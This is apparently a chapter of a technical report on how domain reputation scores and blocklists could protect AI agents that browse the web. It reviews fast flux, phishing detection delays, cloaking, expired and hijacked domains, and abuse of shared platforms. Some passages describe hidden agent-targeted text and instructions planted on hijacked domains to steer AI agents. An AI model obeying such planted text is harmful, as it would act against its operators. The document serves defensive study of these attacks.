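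More recent data suggest that most phishing sites don't use fast flux, although their headline figure seems to show the opposite. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) collected DNS records for 11,932 phishing domains every 30 minutes from June to October 2024. In their introduction, they report that 64.3% of the domains had frequent record changes and 25.8% had record lifetimes under an hour, and they present both figures as signs of possible fast flux.

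The detailed results in the same paper show much less change. Only 21.4% of domains changed their records, at an average interval of 79.4 days rather than every few minutes. Among domains that attackers had registered, 117 of 2,550 (4.6%) changed their records, and Lim and colleagues conclude that such changes are not a common tactic in this group. One common case among the examples they inspected by hand was a domain that had moved from one DNS provider to another.

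The figure for record lifetimes is accurate, but a lifetime under an hour is weak evidence of fast flux, since many legitimate sites have one too. Only 2.1% of the phishing domains had lifetimes under 60 seconds. Lim and colleagues took their domains from blocklists, so they could have missed changes made before a domain was listed. Even so, 4.6% is probably a better guide than 64.3% to how many domains registered for phishing might use fast flux.

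### From machines to registrations

Defenders first responded to fast flux by cleaning up or disconnecting the compromised machines. By early 2008, a committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, had concluded that this was not working. Its *SSAC Advisory on Fast Flux Hosting and DNS* (2008) reports that malware was infecting new computers faster than anyone could find and disinfect the old ones.

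The committee focused on registered domain names, which attackers could not get from a botnet. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, could refuse automated changes to a domain's name servers. They could also require name-server records to stay valid for at least 30 minutes, which would slow double flux. A list with a one-hour delay would still miss a 30-minute lifetime entirely, so this measure helps investigators more than it helps lists.

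Suspending the domain name goes further because it cuts off every address behind the name at once. Holz and colleagues proposed lists of fast-flux domains that registrars could use to suspend names and internet providers could use to block lookups. In their seven-week measurement, blocking 33 names would have had the same effect as listing 18,214 addresses. But registrars had no common duty to act on complaints. ICANN notes that fast flux is not illegal in itself and that the registries, which run top-level domains such as .com, wanted clear evidence of abuse.

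The 2016 takedown of Avalanche shows how much work such action can take. This criminal platform had distributed malware and run phishing campaigns since 2009, using double flux to resist takedowns. German authorities began investigating it in 2012. On 30 November 2016, investigators in 30 countries acted together. They seized 39 servers, had hosting companies take another 221 offline, and arrested five people, according to INTERPOL's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016). They also seized, blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domains.

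There were so many domains partly because the malware generated names by formula. An infected machine could try many names in turn, and the attackers needed to control only one of them to regain contact. Defenders therefore had to deal with names that nobody had registered yet. Eurojust's *Operation Avalanche* (2017) describes concerns that some countries' laws did not allow authorities to seize such "unborn" domains. Eurojust's cybercrime expert advised that the names would exist by the time of the operation. The names spanned more than 60 top-level domains, according to *Avalanche* (2016) by Shadowserver, a security foundation that had spent 18 months helping to prepare the operation.

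The operation did not remove the malware, but it cut the criminals off from the infected machines, which blocking individual addresses could hardly have done against double flux. It took place about seven years after Avalanche began operating, and investigators had postponed it from 2015 to identify the people responsible. An egress control can benefit from suspensions that have already happened, but it can't wait for new ones because it has to decide about a connection within moments.

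### The 2025 advisory

Fast flux was still in use more than eight years later. On 3 April 2025, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory on it with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. NSA (2025) described fast flux as a national security threat when announcing the advisory.

The advisory reports that attackers used fast flux with Hive and Nefilim ransomware, and that Gamaredon, a Russian hacking group, uses it to make IP blocking less effective. It also describes "bulletproof" hosting companies, which disregard or evade abuse complaints and police requests. One of them advertised fast flux as protection against Spamhaus's blocklists, promising that only its relays would be listed and not its customers' own servers. A reputation score for a relay's address can therefore be accurate about the relay but give no information about the server behind it.

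The advisory warns that many networks cannot detect and block fast flux. Some protective DNS services may miss it as well, so CISA and its partners tell organisations to ask their provider whether they are protected. They want providers to combine several signals, including threat feeds, the number of addresses behind a name, short record lifetimes and addresses in inconsistent locations. Providers should then block or sinkhole the domains, filter traffic by reputation and share what they find. To limit false alarms, the advisory suggests putting expected content delivery networks on an allow list.

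The advisory does not estimate how common fast flux is or how well the recommended methods work, and it acknowledges that quickly telling malicious from legitimate rotation is still difficult. In *Joint Guidance*, New Zealand's NCSC said it would add fast-flux indicators to its threat feed "if they become available".

Criminals could still buy fast-flux services in 2026. *Silent Push Tracks a Mass Phishing Operation Through Fast Flux* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the security company Silent Push became a customer of one provider and found an active global phishing operation. Kelly calls the operation nearly impossible to detect, but Silent Push sells tools for detecting such operations, which is a reason to doubt the description.

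### Which identifier an agent's list should score

According to the delay formula, listing works better against identifiers that attackers keep for a long time. The table applies the formula to four illustrative lifetimes. The four-day case is close to the average lifetime that ICANN's committee reported for phishing sites in 2007.

| Identifier and lifetime | Covered with a 1-hour delay | With a 1-day delay | With a 5-day delay |
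|---|---|---|---|
| Address, 5 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Domain, 4 days | 99% | 75% | 0% |
| Domain, 10 days | 99.6% | 90% | 50% |
| Hosting network, 150 days | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 96.7% |

*Disposable Domains, Durable Hosting* (Johnson, 2026) describes a real case like the one in the last row. Johnson followed four attack campaigns for five months. Their later stages differed, but the page that lured victims always came from the same bulletproof host's network. A list that scored the whole network could have blocked a new domain there before anyone reported it. The case covers only one network, though, and doesn't show how many attackers stay on the same network for that long.

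Scoring a whole network works badly when legitimate sites share it with malicious ones. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) studied 1.52 million domains that security tools first flagged between January and May 2026. They classified about 1.36 million of these as created by attackers. About 588,000 of those, or 43%, used the network of Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery service. Two addresses each served more than 230,000 attack domains.

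This is almost the reverse of fast flux, because a huge number of hostile names share one address. It defeats address lists just as well, because blocking a shared Cloudflare address also blocks the legitimate sites that use it. It also undermines the score that Holz and colleagues designed, since all the addresses belong to one company's network. The 2025 advisory suggests an allow list of content delivery networks, but that list must exempt them only from the test for rotation. If it exempted every site they carry, an agent could reach hundreds of thousands of attack domains.

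An agent's list should therefore attach most of its scores to domain names. It can also penalize networks whose operators tolerate abuse, and let scores for individual IP addresses expire quickly. Connections directly to an IP address have no domain name to score, so the egress control should refuse them by default, with exceptions for the few a task needs.

Attackers can also replace domain names, though this costs more than rotating compromised machines. Mashood and Nabeel found that 77.9% of the attack domains belonged to batches of at least five with the same registrar and registration date. The largest batch contained 2,168 names. A list could use this pattern to lower the score of a new domain when others from its batch prove hostile. However, large registrars sell many names every day, so some of these batches probably mix domains from unrelated buyers, including legitimate buyers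 the study did not count. If an attacker registers a name for one visit by one agent and then abandons it, the name may be in use as briefly as a fast-flux address, and a list based on past conduct will again cover none of that use.

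## Domain scoring and phishing blocklists

A domain registered for a single attack has no history to score, so defenders also use other evidence, such as who sold the name, what it resembles and patterns in its DNS records. Most measurements of how well this works come from phishing, because phishers constantly need new domains and several organisations publish lists of the phishing domains they find.

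### What a new name reveals

The simplest evidence for scoring a domain is its age. Bilge, Kirda and colleagues (2011), in *EXPOSURE*, checked 45,000 domains that were more than a year old and found that security tools rated only 40 (0.09%) as risky. Being new is weaker evidence that a domain is hostile, since legitimate businesses register new names every day. An old domain can also mislead if an attacker has broken into the site and added a phishing page.

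Price matters because phishers buy domain names in quantity. Lim and colleagues report that .top names cost about $1 and that 12% of the phishing domains they collected used .top. Freenom gave away .tk names until early 2023. Lim and colleagues counted 10,931 .tk names registered for phishing in 2022, but only 52 in the first ten months of 2024. Some phishers may have moved to China's .cn, where phishing registrations more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. The largest share of phishing domains, 31%, used .com, which cost about $6, and a usable score can't treat every .com name as suspicious.

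Some registrars make bulk buying easy. Three registrars in the Alibaba group sold about 15% of the names that Lim and colleagues identified as bulk purchases. Without each registrar's total sales, it is hard to tell whether that is more than the group's market share.

The domain name itself may imitate a brand. About 36% of the phishing domains contained the name of a frequently impersonated company, and 26% used a variant of one, for example with a letter changed or a hyphen added. Another 28% contained no English word and looked random. These shares don't give a false-alarm rate, because Lim and colleagues did not count legitimate domains with the same traits, which could include a reseller's site with a brand in its name.

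### Scoring by history and neighbours

Around 2010 researchers began combining such clues into a single score. Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues describe one such system, Notos, in *Building a Dynamic Reputation System for DNS*. It used a database of past DNS answers, drawn partly from the lookups of 1.4 million customers of a US internet provider. To score a domain, Notos retrieved the IP addresses that the domain and its subdomains had used, and the other domain names hosted on the same networks. It then computed 41 features from this data, including the number of countries the addresses were in, the spelling patterns of the neighbouring names and the number of malware samples that had contacted the domain. A classifier trained on known good and bad domains turned the features into a score.

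Notos caught 96.8% of the malicious domains in its main test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.38%. The legitimate domains in that test belonged to the 500 most popular sites. When Antonakakis and colleagues used the 100,000 most popular sites instead, detection fell to 80.6% and false alarms rose to 0.6%. They think the longer list included many sites without professional management, and about 5% of its domains had appeared on a blocklist. An agent that researches unfamiliar subjects will visit many sites outside the top 500, so the 80.6% detection rate is probably the better guide.

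The scores gave early warning. Of 10,294 domains that Notos rated as bad on 1 August 2009, 78% appeared on a public blocklist within 60 days. Antonakakis and colleagues could not determine whether the rest were malicious. Notos could not accurately score a new domain on IP addresses with no history, and it penalized legitimate sites hosted on networks with bad reputations, including the site of the gym chain Gold's Gym.

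EXPOSURE avoided that problem by ignoring the neighbours' records. Its 15 features came mainly from the timing of lookups and the contents of the answers. For instance, a sudden rise and fall in lookups suggests that somebody used a name briefly and then abandoned it. When Bilge and colleagues tested it on domains already known to be malicious or benign, it caught about 98% of the malicious ones, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

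They then ran it on two and a half months of recorded traffic, where it flagged 17,686 of 300,000 domains. Cross-checks suggested that 7.9% of the flagged domains were benign. These were only about 0.5% of all the apparently benign domains in the traffic, so the false-alarm rate was low. The checks found no information about another 16% of the flagged domains. If all of those were harmless too, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong.

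EXPOSURE needed at least 20 lookups to classify a domain, which excluded 4.5 million of the 4.8 million names in the recorded traffic. The domain of a page built to attack one company's agent might never receive that many.

PREDATOR scores a domain name when someone registers it, before anybody has looked it up. According to Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm*, it relies on the assumption that malicious buyers behave differently from legitimate ones. It looks for signs of bulk buying, such as a burst of registrations with similar names. Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016), in *PREDATOR*, tested it on five months of .com and .net registrations. It caught 70% of the malicious domains with a false-alarm rate of 0.35%, typically days or weeks before blocklists did.

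The three systems were tested on different data, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable, but it makes sense that a system that sees only the registration would miss more. PREDATOR is the only one of the three that could score a name before its first visitor arrives, provided that the attacker bought it in a recognisable way. An attacker who buys one plausible name for a single attack gives PREDATOR little to detect.

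### Scoring in use today

By September 2023, the registries that run the .nl, .eu and .uk domain endings were using machine learning to check new registrations, according to slides from the DNS Abuse Institute (2023). The slides describe possible responses to a detection ranging from no action to deletion of the domain. A registry can therefore respond to a doubtful score by asking the buyer for more information, but an egress control must decide too quickly for that.

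Security companies sell similar scores to network operators. Palo Alto Networks uses registration records in its DNS filter. Based on its own measurements, the company reports finding malicious domains 9.25 days earlier on average than a well-known public scanner, which it does not name.

Browsers provide the most widespread protection. All the major ones check the addresses their users visit against a service such as Google Safe Browsing or Microsoft SmartScreen, and warn the user if the service flags the page as harmful. An agent that fetches pages with a simple program instead of a browser doesn't get this check unless its operator adds it.

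### How long phishing goes unlisted

Lim and colleagues measured the lifespans of 690,502 phishing domains over the 39 months ending in October 2024. They classified 66.1% as registered for phishing and the rest as compromised. The median time from registration to detection by a blocklist was 16.3 days for domains registered for phishing and 86 days for compromised ones. Domains stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection.

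The 16.3 days are counted from when someone registers the name, not from when the attack begins, so they don't measure the listing delay. A phisher may buy a name and leave it idle for two weeks. If a blocklist then adds it an hour after the first phishing message, the measured time will still be about two weeks. Idle time also makes a domain's age less useful as a warning.

For a compromised site, the time from registration to detection includes the period before the compromise. The median of 86 days is therefore surprisingly short, since it implies that half of these sites were registered, compromised and detected in under three months. Some of them were probably attackers' own domains. Lim and colleagues used four criteria to identify domains registered by attackers, such as whether the name imitated a brand, and treated the rest as compromised. An attacker's domain with an ordinary name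 could easily have met none of the criteria. Mashood and Nabeel's more recent study, which covered malicious domains of all kinds, classified roughly nine in ten as registered by attackers.

The 11.5-day figure measures the time until a domain disappeared from its registry's records, and the phishing page itself may have gone offline sooner. This delay matters most to people and agents without an up-to-date blocklist, because an egress control can block a listed domain whether or not it still exists.

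Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured time from the first victim instead. Phishing pages often load images or scripts from the company they imitate, so that company can see the requests in its own records. Oest and colleagues worked with a large financial company to analyse a year of these requests, ending in September 2019. The data covered 404,628 phishing addresses and about 39% of the known phishing hosts that imitated the company.

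An average attack lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it almost nine hours after the first victim's visit, when about 63% of the victims had already visited. That left about 37% of the visits for a list to block. The delay-and-lifetime formula gives a higher figure, up to 57% for a nine-hour delay in a 21-hour attack, because it doesn't account for victims arriving faster in the early hours.

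Detection did not protect everyone immediately. Oest and colleagues estimated the effect of browser warnings by comparing victims whose browsers had built-in protection with all victims. An hour after detection, attacks were about 72% as effective as before. This fell to 44% after two hours and stayed below 10% from the seventh hour. Browsers keep local copies of blocklists, which take time to update, and an agent's egress control could have the same delay.

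Nine hours and 16.3 days can both be accurate. If most attacks last about a day, much of the 16.3 days was probably idle time. Different samples may also explain some of the gap, since Oest and colleagues studied a single heavily targeted company that was actively looking for phishing pages. Their measurement, which starts when the attack begins, is the relevant one for an agent, because a domain can't harm it before then.

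The choice of list can add days to the delay. Lim and colleagues found that the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, usually listed a domain first. Four other lists followed after a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days. Some other lists took far longer, but the researchers started collecting those almost three years after APWG's, which probably exaggerates the longest delays.

### What today's lists catch

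Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, tested three free threat lists against a week of DNS answers they recorded in June 2025 on a network that serves hundreds of research and education institutions. The answers contained 1.79 million distinct names. A list from LevelBlue's Open Threat Exchange matched 27 of them, HaGeZi's Threat Intelligence Feed matched 2,907, and a malware list from a university in Toulouse matched 236.

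Only 30 names matched more than one list. The HaGeZi feed shared three matches with LevelBlue's list and 27 with the Toulouse list, while the LevelBlue and Toulouse lists shared none. An operator who switched from one list to another would have blocked an almost entirely different set of names. The lists differ partly because LevelBlue's covers phishing and scams, while the Toulouse list covers malware.

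These counts can't establish which list is best, because Plonka and colleagues had no independent record of which names were hostile. The 2,907 matches could reflect better coverage, more false alarms or both. The lists seldom include reasons for their entries, which makes the entries hard to check. In at least one case, one maintainer kept blocking a popular name that another deliberately left unblocked, so an agent's operator would have to decide which maintainer to trust.

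In *PhishLang*, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2024) started from phishing sites they had found themselves. Their detector uses a small language model to read a page's source code. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they ran it on a live feed of newly issued website certificates, and it flagged 25,796 sites. Two reviewers confirmed about 96% of a sample of 2,500 as phishing.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh checked whether two browser services and two public blocklists already covered the sites. They reported the sites each service had missed, then watched for up to a week. The table shows coverage before and after reporting for 1,595 ordinary phishing sites and 306 whose scripts tried to hide the attack from automated checks.

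| Service | Ordinary sites, before | Ordinary sites, after | Evasive scripts, before | Evasive scripts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 51% | 84% | 35% | 70% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 34% | 74% | 27% | 75% |
| OpenPhish | 23% | 47% | 9% | 28% |
| PhishTank | 15% | 37% | 4% | 19% |

Even the best service had missed about half of the ordinary sites when the detector found them. Reporting the sites seems to have helped a great deal, and the browser services typically took about four to six hours to respond to reports of ordinary sites. But there was no comparison group of unreported sites, so the services might have found some of the reported sites anyway. The improvement also depended on somebody finding the sites, and the people who normally report phishing may never see a hostile page that is visible only to agents.

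### Cheap names and changing pages

Hao, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the domain registration behavior of spammers*, describe spammers registering enormous numbers of domains to get around blocklists and takedowns. When a list blocks one domain, the campaign continues on the others.

Lim and colleagues classified only 7.9% of their phishing domains as bulk registrations, a far smaller share than Mashood and Nabeel found in batches. This is partly because Lim and colleagues also required the names to be similar, so they would have missed a batch of unrelated names. The stricter definition should produce fewer false alarms, but attackers can evade it more easily.

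The other common form of evasion is cloaking, in which a site checks a visitor's IP address, browser or other details for signs of a security scanner and, if it finds them, returns a harmless page or an error. Oest and colleagues describe this as normal for modern phishing sites. Cloaking undermines any score that depends on inspecting the page, because the scanner and the victim see different things.

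Cloaking seems to happen mostly on the website rather than in the DNS. Lim and colleagues looked up phishing domains through ten DNS services around the world and found no evidence that the answers depended on location. This is slightly encouraging for protective DNS, because a filter that scores names and addresses probably gets the same records as the victim, even when the website hides the phishing page from a scanner.

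Cloaking could also target AI agents, which often identify themselves by name when they request a page. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) compared the pages that popular websites sent to an ordinary browser in October 2026 with the pages the same sites sent in response to otherwise identical requests carrying an agent's name. They fetched the browser's version several times to allow for ordinary changes, such as new headlines.

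Among 4,705 popular sites, 74% sent the same page to a visitor identifying itself as ChatGPT-User, 21% refused it and 5% sent a different page. Many of the differences were not specific to AI, since 2.9% of sites also changed the page for an unknown bot. The refusals seem to be aimed largely at impostors. When Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real page fetcher to request pages that sites had refused to their imitation of it, they received 77% of them.

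Text meant only for agents was rare. Chen and colleagues found four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. Three provided documentation or an introduction to it, and the fourth, a major news publisher, inserted sponsored text from a bank. They also searched for wording typical of attempts to steer AI models and found it on 77 sites. Of these, 76 sent the same text to browsers, so an ordinary scanner would have seen nearly all of it.

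This is weak evidence about hostile sites, which have more reason to hide and are unlikely to be among the most popular. Chen and colleagues tested real agent traffic on only 326 pages, so they could have missed text that sites show only to verified agents. They suggest that services that answer questions from web pages should also fetch each page as a browser and flag text that appears only in the agent's copy. A reputation service could do the same before scoring a page.

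### Careless and careful attackers

Domain scoring works best against attackers who work in bulk and take few precautions. Bilge and colleagues ran EXPOSURE for two weeks at an internet provider with about 30,000 customers, and it found 3,117 malicious domains that were not in its training data. Of these, 2,821 came from a single operation whose malware generated domain names by formula. Those names lasted 1.2 days on average, so a blocklist with a one-day delay could have covered at most about 17% of their use. EXPOSURE could detect their shared pattern without waiting for a report on each one.

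Phishers who imitated the US Postal Service also followed an obvious pattern. Lim and colleagues classified 90% of their domains as registered for phishing, and .top was the most common ending. Blocklists detected the domains a median of 1.4 days after registration. For the Russian retailer Ozon, whose imitators favoured .tk, the median was 1.3 days. Both figures include any time the domains sat idle before being used, so blocklists probably listed them even sooner after phishing began. Lim and colleagues suggest that closer monitoring or simpler tactics may explain the quick detection.

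Blocklists detected domains that imitated Microsoft a median of 440 days after registration. Nearly half of these domains were presumed compromised sites, for which the count includes the time before the compromise, so the figure doesn't mean that the attacks ran for over a year. Still, a domain's age would have been little help, because many of these domains were already old when a blocklist detected them.

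A few careful attackers can do most of the damage. In the data that Oest and colleagues analysed, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, so a blocklist that stopped every smaller attack would have protected only about 11% of the victims. Some of the large campaigns stayed online for as long as nine months on a single compromised domain.

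## Reputable domains in hostile hands

An attacker who controls an old, respected domain has little need to evade a reputation score, because somebody else has already earned a good one. The score is attached to the domain name, but the site's behavior depends on who controls the domain and what they publish there. Both can change while the name stays the same, leaving the score out of date until new evidence arrives.

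Attackers can get the use of a good name in four ways:

| Route | Who holds the domain name | Who controls the hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domain | A new owner | The new owner |
| Forgotten DNS record | The original owner | Whoever claimed the service that the record points to |
| Compromised site | The original owner | An intruder, alongside the owner |
| Shared platform | The platform | One customer among millions |

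The registered owner changes only when a domain expires, so a defence that looks for new owners will miss the other three.

### Expired domains

If an owner stops paying for a domain, the name eventually goes back on sale. People and programs that relied on the old owner may keep contacting the domain, and nothing warns them that it has a new owner. Researchers use the term "residual trust" for the trust that stays attached to a name after its owner changes.

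*Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So et al., 2022) measured how much of this traffic a buyer with a small budget could get. Specialist companies buy the most marketable expired names within seconds, so the researchers chose from what was left. They looked for names with more than a million recorded lookups before expiry, whether or not the names were short or memorable, and found 550 candidates. They discarded 321 as near-copies of others, lost 57 to other buyers and registered the remaining 172. With 29 more from a pilot phase, they had 201 domains for $1,464.64, or about $7 each.

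Between August and December 2019, servers at these domains received about 651 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses. Some came from bots that scan the whole internet. To filter these out, So and colleagues ran 52 servers with no domain name and counted every address that contacted one of them as a bot. They also used other clues, such as whether a visitor asked for a page that had existed under the old owner. About 51% of the addresses that made web requests seemed to belong to visitors looking for the old service, and about 44% behaved like bots.

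A few domains received nearly all of the genuine traffic. Only 7% of the 201 domains got more than 1% of their visitors through residual trust. One former torrent tracker, a service that helped file-sharing programs find each other, accounted for about three quarters of all the addresses requesting an old service. Most of the domains would have been almost worthless to an attacker, but they cost only $7 each, so an attacker can afford to buy many that turn out to be useless.

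The more worrying cases involved programs contacting other programs. One domain had collected usage statistics from computer labs for a product that, according to its website, more than a thousand colleges trusted. Of the addresses that contacted this domain, 87% were still requesting the old service. Another domain had served a code library used in Android apps. A hostile owner could have collected the data these programs sent or returned false replies. Because So and colleagues returned only an error page, their study measures the opportunity for harm rather than actual harm.

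Traffic to both domains stayed steady throughout the study. A person may notice that a familiar site looks wrong, but a program keeps calling the same address until somebody reconfigures it, and an agent with a saved list of tools could easily do the same. Encryption doesn't help, since the new owner can get a valid certificate. More than six months after So and colleagues bought one of the domains, a cryptocurrency news site was still loading a script from it, so the news site's visitors could have run a stranger's code even though that site had never changed hands.

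The study measured traffic rather than reputation scores, and many of the domains probably had poor scores to pass on, since about 21% had been gambling sites and 16% had links to crime. But hostile buyers certainly do register expired domains. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) identified two groups of expired domains that somebody later registered again for malicious use over a six-year period: 27,758 from public blocklists and 238,279 contacted by malware.

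The problem also affects systems that accept a domain name as proof of identity. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years* (2026) describes research that found trust records persisted after a domain's ownership ended in web certificates, a naming system for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, and Maven Central, a large repository of software libraries.

### Forgotten records

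Organisations often run part of a website on a cloud service and use a DNS record to point a subdomain at it. If they close the service but leave the record in place, somebody else may be able to claim the service and publish under the organisation's name. The main website keeps working, so the organisation may not notice.

In February 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs noticed links to pornographic videos on a subdomain of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He alerted the security company Infoblox, which attributed them to an attacker it calls Hazy Hawk. *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor* (Portal and Burton, 2025) reports that since at least December 2023 Hazy Hawk had hijacked subdomains of dozens of major organisations, including Australia's health department, the University of California, Berkeley, and the accounting firm Deloitte.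 The links led to scams and malware, and the CDC's credibility helped them rank well in search results. An agent searching for sources could have found these pages on a government domain.

Infoblox sells DNS security, but a largely academic team had already documented the same kind of hijacking. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) monitored domain names that pointed to cloud services from 2020 to 2023, expanding from 1.5 million names to 3.1 million. They looked for the same new content on unrelated organisations' sites and found 20,904 hijacks, which affected 31% of the Fortune 500. More than 300 organisations confirmed the abuse. Over a third of the hijacks lasted longer than 65 days.

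Hijackers were still using this route in April 2026, when security consultant Alex Shakhov found 34 hijacked university subdomains, according to EdScoop's *Threat actor hijacked subdomains at 30+ major universities, researcher found*. MIT, Harvard and Stanford were among the victims.

The usual signs of a trustworthy domain were misleading in these cases. About 98.5% of the parent domains that Frieß and colleagues found were more than a year old, and most were more than ten. The team also checked the hijacked names on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security vendors. Only 135, less than 1%, had a warning from any vendor.

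Some of those missing warnings are defensible. About 75% of the hijacked pages that Frieß and colleagues collected were meant to manipulate search rankings, largely for gambling sites, and almost none distributed malware. Schulmann, one of the study's authors, writes in a summary that they found no evidence of attackers targeting particular domains, for example for political reasons. But the attackers could have used the same domains to publish something worse, such as hidden instructions for agents, and the vendors' verdicts would have given little warning.

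A related weakness, known as Sitting Ducks, can give an attacker control of an entire domain. Many owners use an outside DNS provider to answer lookups for their domain. If the provider has no record of the domain and doesn't check who owns it, somebody else may be able to claim it there. In 2024, the security company Eclypsium estimated that about a million domains were exposed, and it confirmed more than 30,000 hijacks since 2019. Later that year, Infoblox's *DNS Predators Hijack Domains to Supply Their Attack Infrastructure* reported 800,000 vulnerable domains and about 70,000 hijacked ones. The victims included well-known brands, non-profits and government bodies. According to Krebs on Security, attackers have used such domains to phish, send spam and control malware.

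Independent evidence supports the existence of the weakness. Slides by Tudor, a threat researcher, list two warnings that Matt Bryant published in 2016, one covering 20,000 exposed domains and the other 120,000. The counts of actual hijacks are less certain because they come from two companies that sell protection, and one count is more than twice the other, although a later date and a wider search may explain some of the gap.

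### Compromised sites

An intruder who breaks into a web server can add hostile pages without changing the domain or its DNS records. Lim and colleagues classified about a third of phishing domains as compromised. The owner's own pages usually keep working, so most visitors have nothing to complain about and the site still earns good ratings. Frieß and colleagues describe intruders who use cloaking to show the added pages only to search engine crawlers, so an owner who checked the site in a browser would see nothing wrong.

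Portal and Burton report that in November 2024 Hazy Hawk gained control of a page on js.org, a site that gives free subdomains to people who write JavaScript. A developer, Jeff Tian, had claimed the page six years earlier. Portal and Burton do not explain how Hazy Hawk gained control, but it used the page to send visitors to scams. Tian heard about it from js.org's maintainers in January. Between November and January, a score based on the page's history would have mostly reflected Tian's conduct.

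Attackers can sometimes exploit a site's reputation without breaking into it. The University of Bristol's website had a page that would forward visitors to any address. Hazy Hawk used it to send people to a subdomain it had hijacked from the tyre maker Michelin. An egress control that checked every step of this redirect would have encountered a university's domain and then a well-known manufacturer's.

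Listing a compromised site also punishes its owner, who is one of the victims. The listing therefore needs to cover only the compromised part of the site and end soon after the owner cleans it up. Lists that cover whole domains can remove an entry quickly, but they can't limit it to part of a site.

### Platforms with millions of honest users

On a shared platform, an attacker can simply open an account. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) measured a campaign that spread malicious modules (packages of reusable code) for the Go programming language. A manual search between March and June 2025 found 2,113 malicious repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub took down the 684 that were still live.

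Removing a repository did not always remove the module, because Go's developers run a service that keeps copies. The study traced 2,289 malicious module versions through Go's distribution system, and some remained available long after the original repositories disappeared. The Go team eventually dealt with 1,377 of them. A coding agent working in Go would normally need access to both GitHub and the copying service, and both would deserve good scores.

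Attackers use general file-sharing sites in a similar way. *From Cracks to Crooks* (2025) studied malware advertised in YouTube videos and found that most of the files were on mainstream services, especially MediaFire. The study attributes this to free hosting, widespread trust and lenient monitoring. Mashood and Nabeel counted 218,808 attack domains on Amazon's cloud service and also suggest that attackers prefer reputable networks. Their count is weaker evidence of a preference, since Amazon also hosts a huge number of legitimate sites.

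A list that gives a whole platform one score must either block every legitimate page on it or allow every hostile one, so either its false-alarm rate or its miss rate there is 100%. Better evidence about the platform as a whole doesn't help. If one page in 10,000 is hostile, a score averaged over all the pages will be almost perfect, and the list will still allow every hostile page. Blocking MediaFire would barely affect an invoice agent, but an agent that writes software may be useless without GitHub.

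Much of the evidence behind domain scores is also uninformative for free-hosted pages. Their DNS records, registration details and IP addresses often describe only the hosting company, so *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset of phishing sites, compares these only for sites that are not on free hosting. It still treats a free-hosted page's text, screenshots and web address as evidence about the page. Lim and colleagues excluded hosting platforms from their analysis, so their detection times reveal little about phishing pages on such platforms.

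### Scoring pages and accounts

The obvious response is to score something smaller than the platform, which is easiest where each customer has a separate subdomain. Many of the CDC links redirected through a page on Blogspot, Google's blogging service, that had first appeared in DNS data only a month earlier. A list that scored subdomains could have treated that page as new instead of giving it the reputation of blogspot.com as a whole. The page was still active in mid-April, about two months after Krebs noticed the CDC links.

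Other platforms, including GitHub, identify the customer in the part of the web address after the domain name. A DNS filter never receives that part. Encryption also hides it from an egress control, unless the control decrypts the traffic or gets the full address from the agent's tools. A control that scores accounts must therefore be more intrusive than one that scores domains.

Scores for single pages also go out of date quickly. *From Cracks to Crooks* reports that attackers typically replaced or moved the hosted malware within 48 hours. A list of file addresses with a one-day delay could therefore cover at most half of each file's use, by the delay formula used earlier for fast flux. A score for the account lasts longer, but new accounts have no record, and honest accounts start out new too.

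Attackers can also fake popularity on GitHub, where users give stars to repositories they approve of. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a repository that looked like a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were suspected fakes. Faking stars is a form of Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to distort a reputation system. The repository's discussion page contained a warning, presumably from a victim, that it hid malware. The star count would have made the repository look more trustworthy to an agent, but reading the discussion might have led the agent to avoid it.

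### Resetting a reputation

The natural remedy for expired domains is to discard the old score when the owner changes, but ownership changes are hard to detect. Lever and colleagues built a tool, Alembic, that flags possible changes from DNS records alone. Registration records would be more direct evidence, but So and colleagues note that many now hide the owner's identity for privacy. A company that moves to a new hosting provider can also look like a new owner in DNS data, so some honest sites will lose their scores without having changed hands.

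A deny list allows connections to unknown services, so resetting a domain's reputation to "unknown" helps only if the egress control requires some positive evidence before allowing a connection.

Cairn, the rating service described earlier, nearly resets the reputations of expired domains automatically. The weight of its evidence halves every three days. Under ICANN's rules, an expired name in a domain such as .com stops working for at least 30 days before anyone else can register it. In 30 days the weight halves ten times, so evidence worth 100 full ratings would shrink to about 0.1 if no new ratings arrived. Cairn's confidence in the site would then be about 0.03, well below the 0.2 that its hard filter required. But Cairn also loses its evidence about honest sites that its agents rarely visit, because that evidence decays just as fast.

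Resetting a domain's bad score after a sale is riskier than resetting a good one. An honest buyer of a former gambling site deserves a fresh start, but a criminal could get one by transferring a blocklisted domain to another account. A cautious list would discard a good history immediately after an apparent sale and let a bad one expire slowly. This is unfair to some honest buyers, though they can check a domain's record before paying for it.

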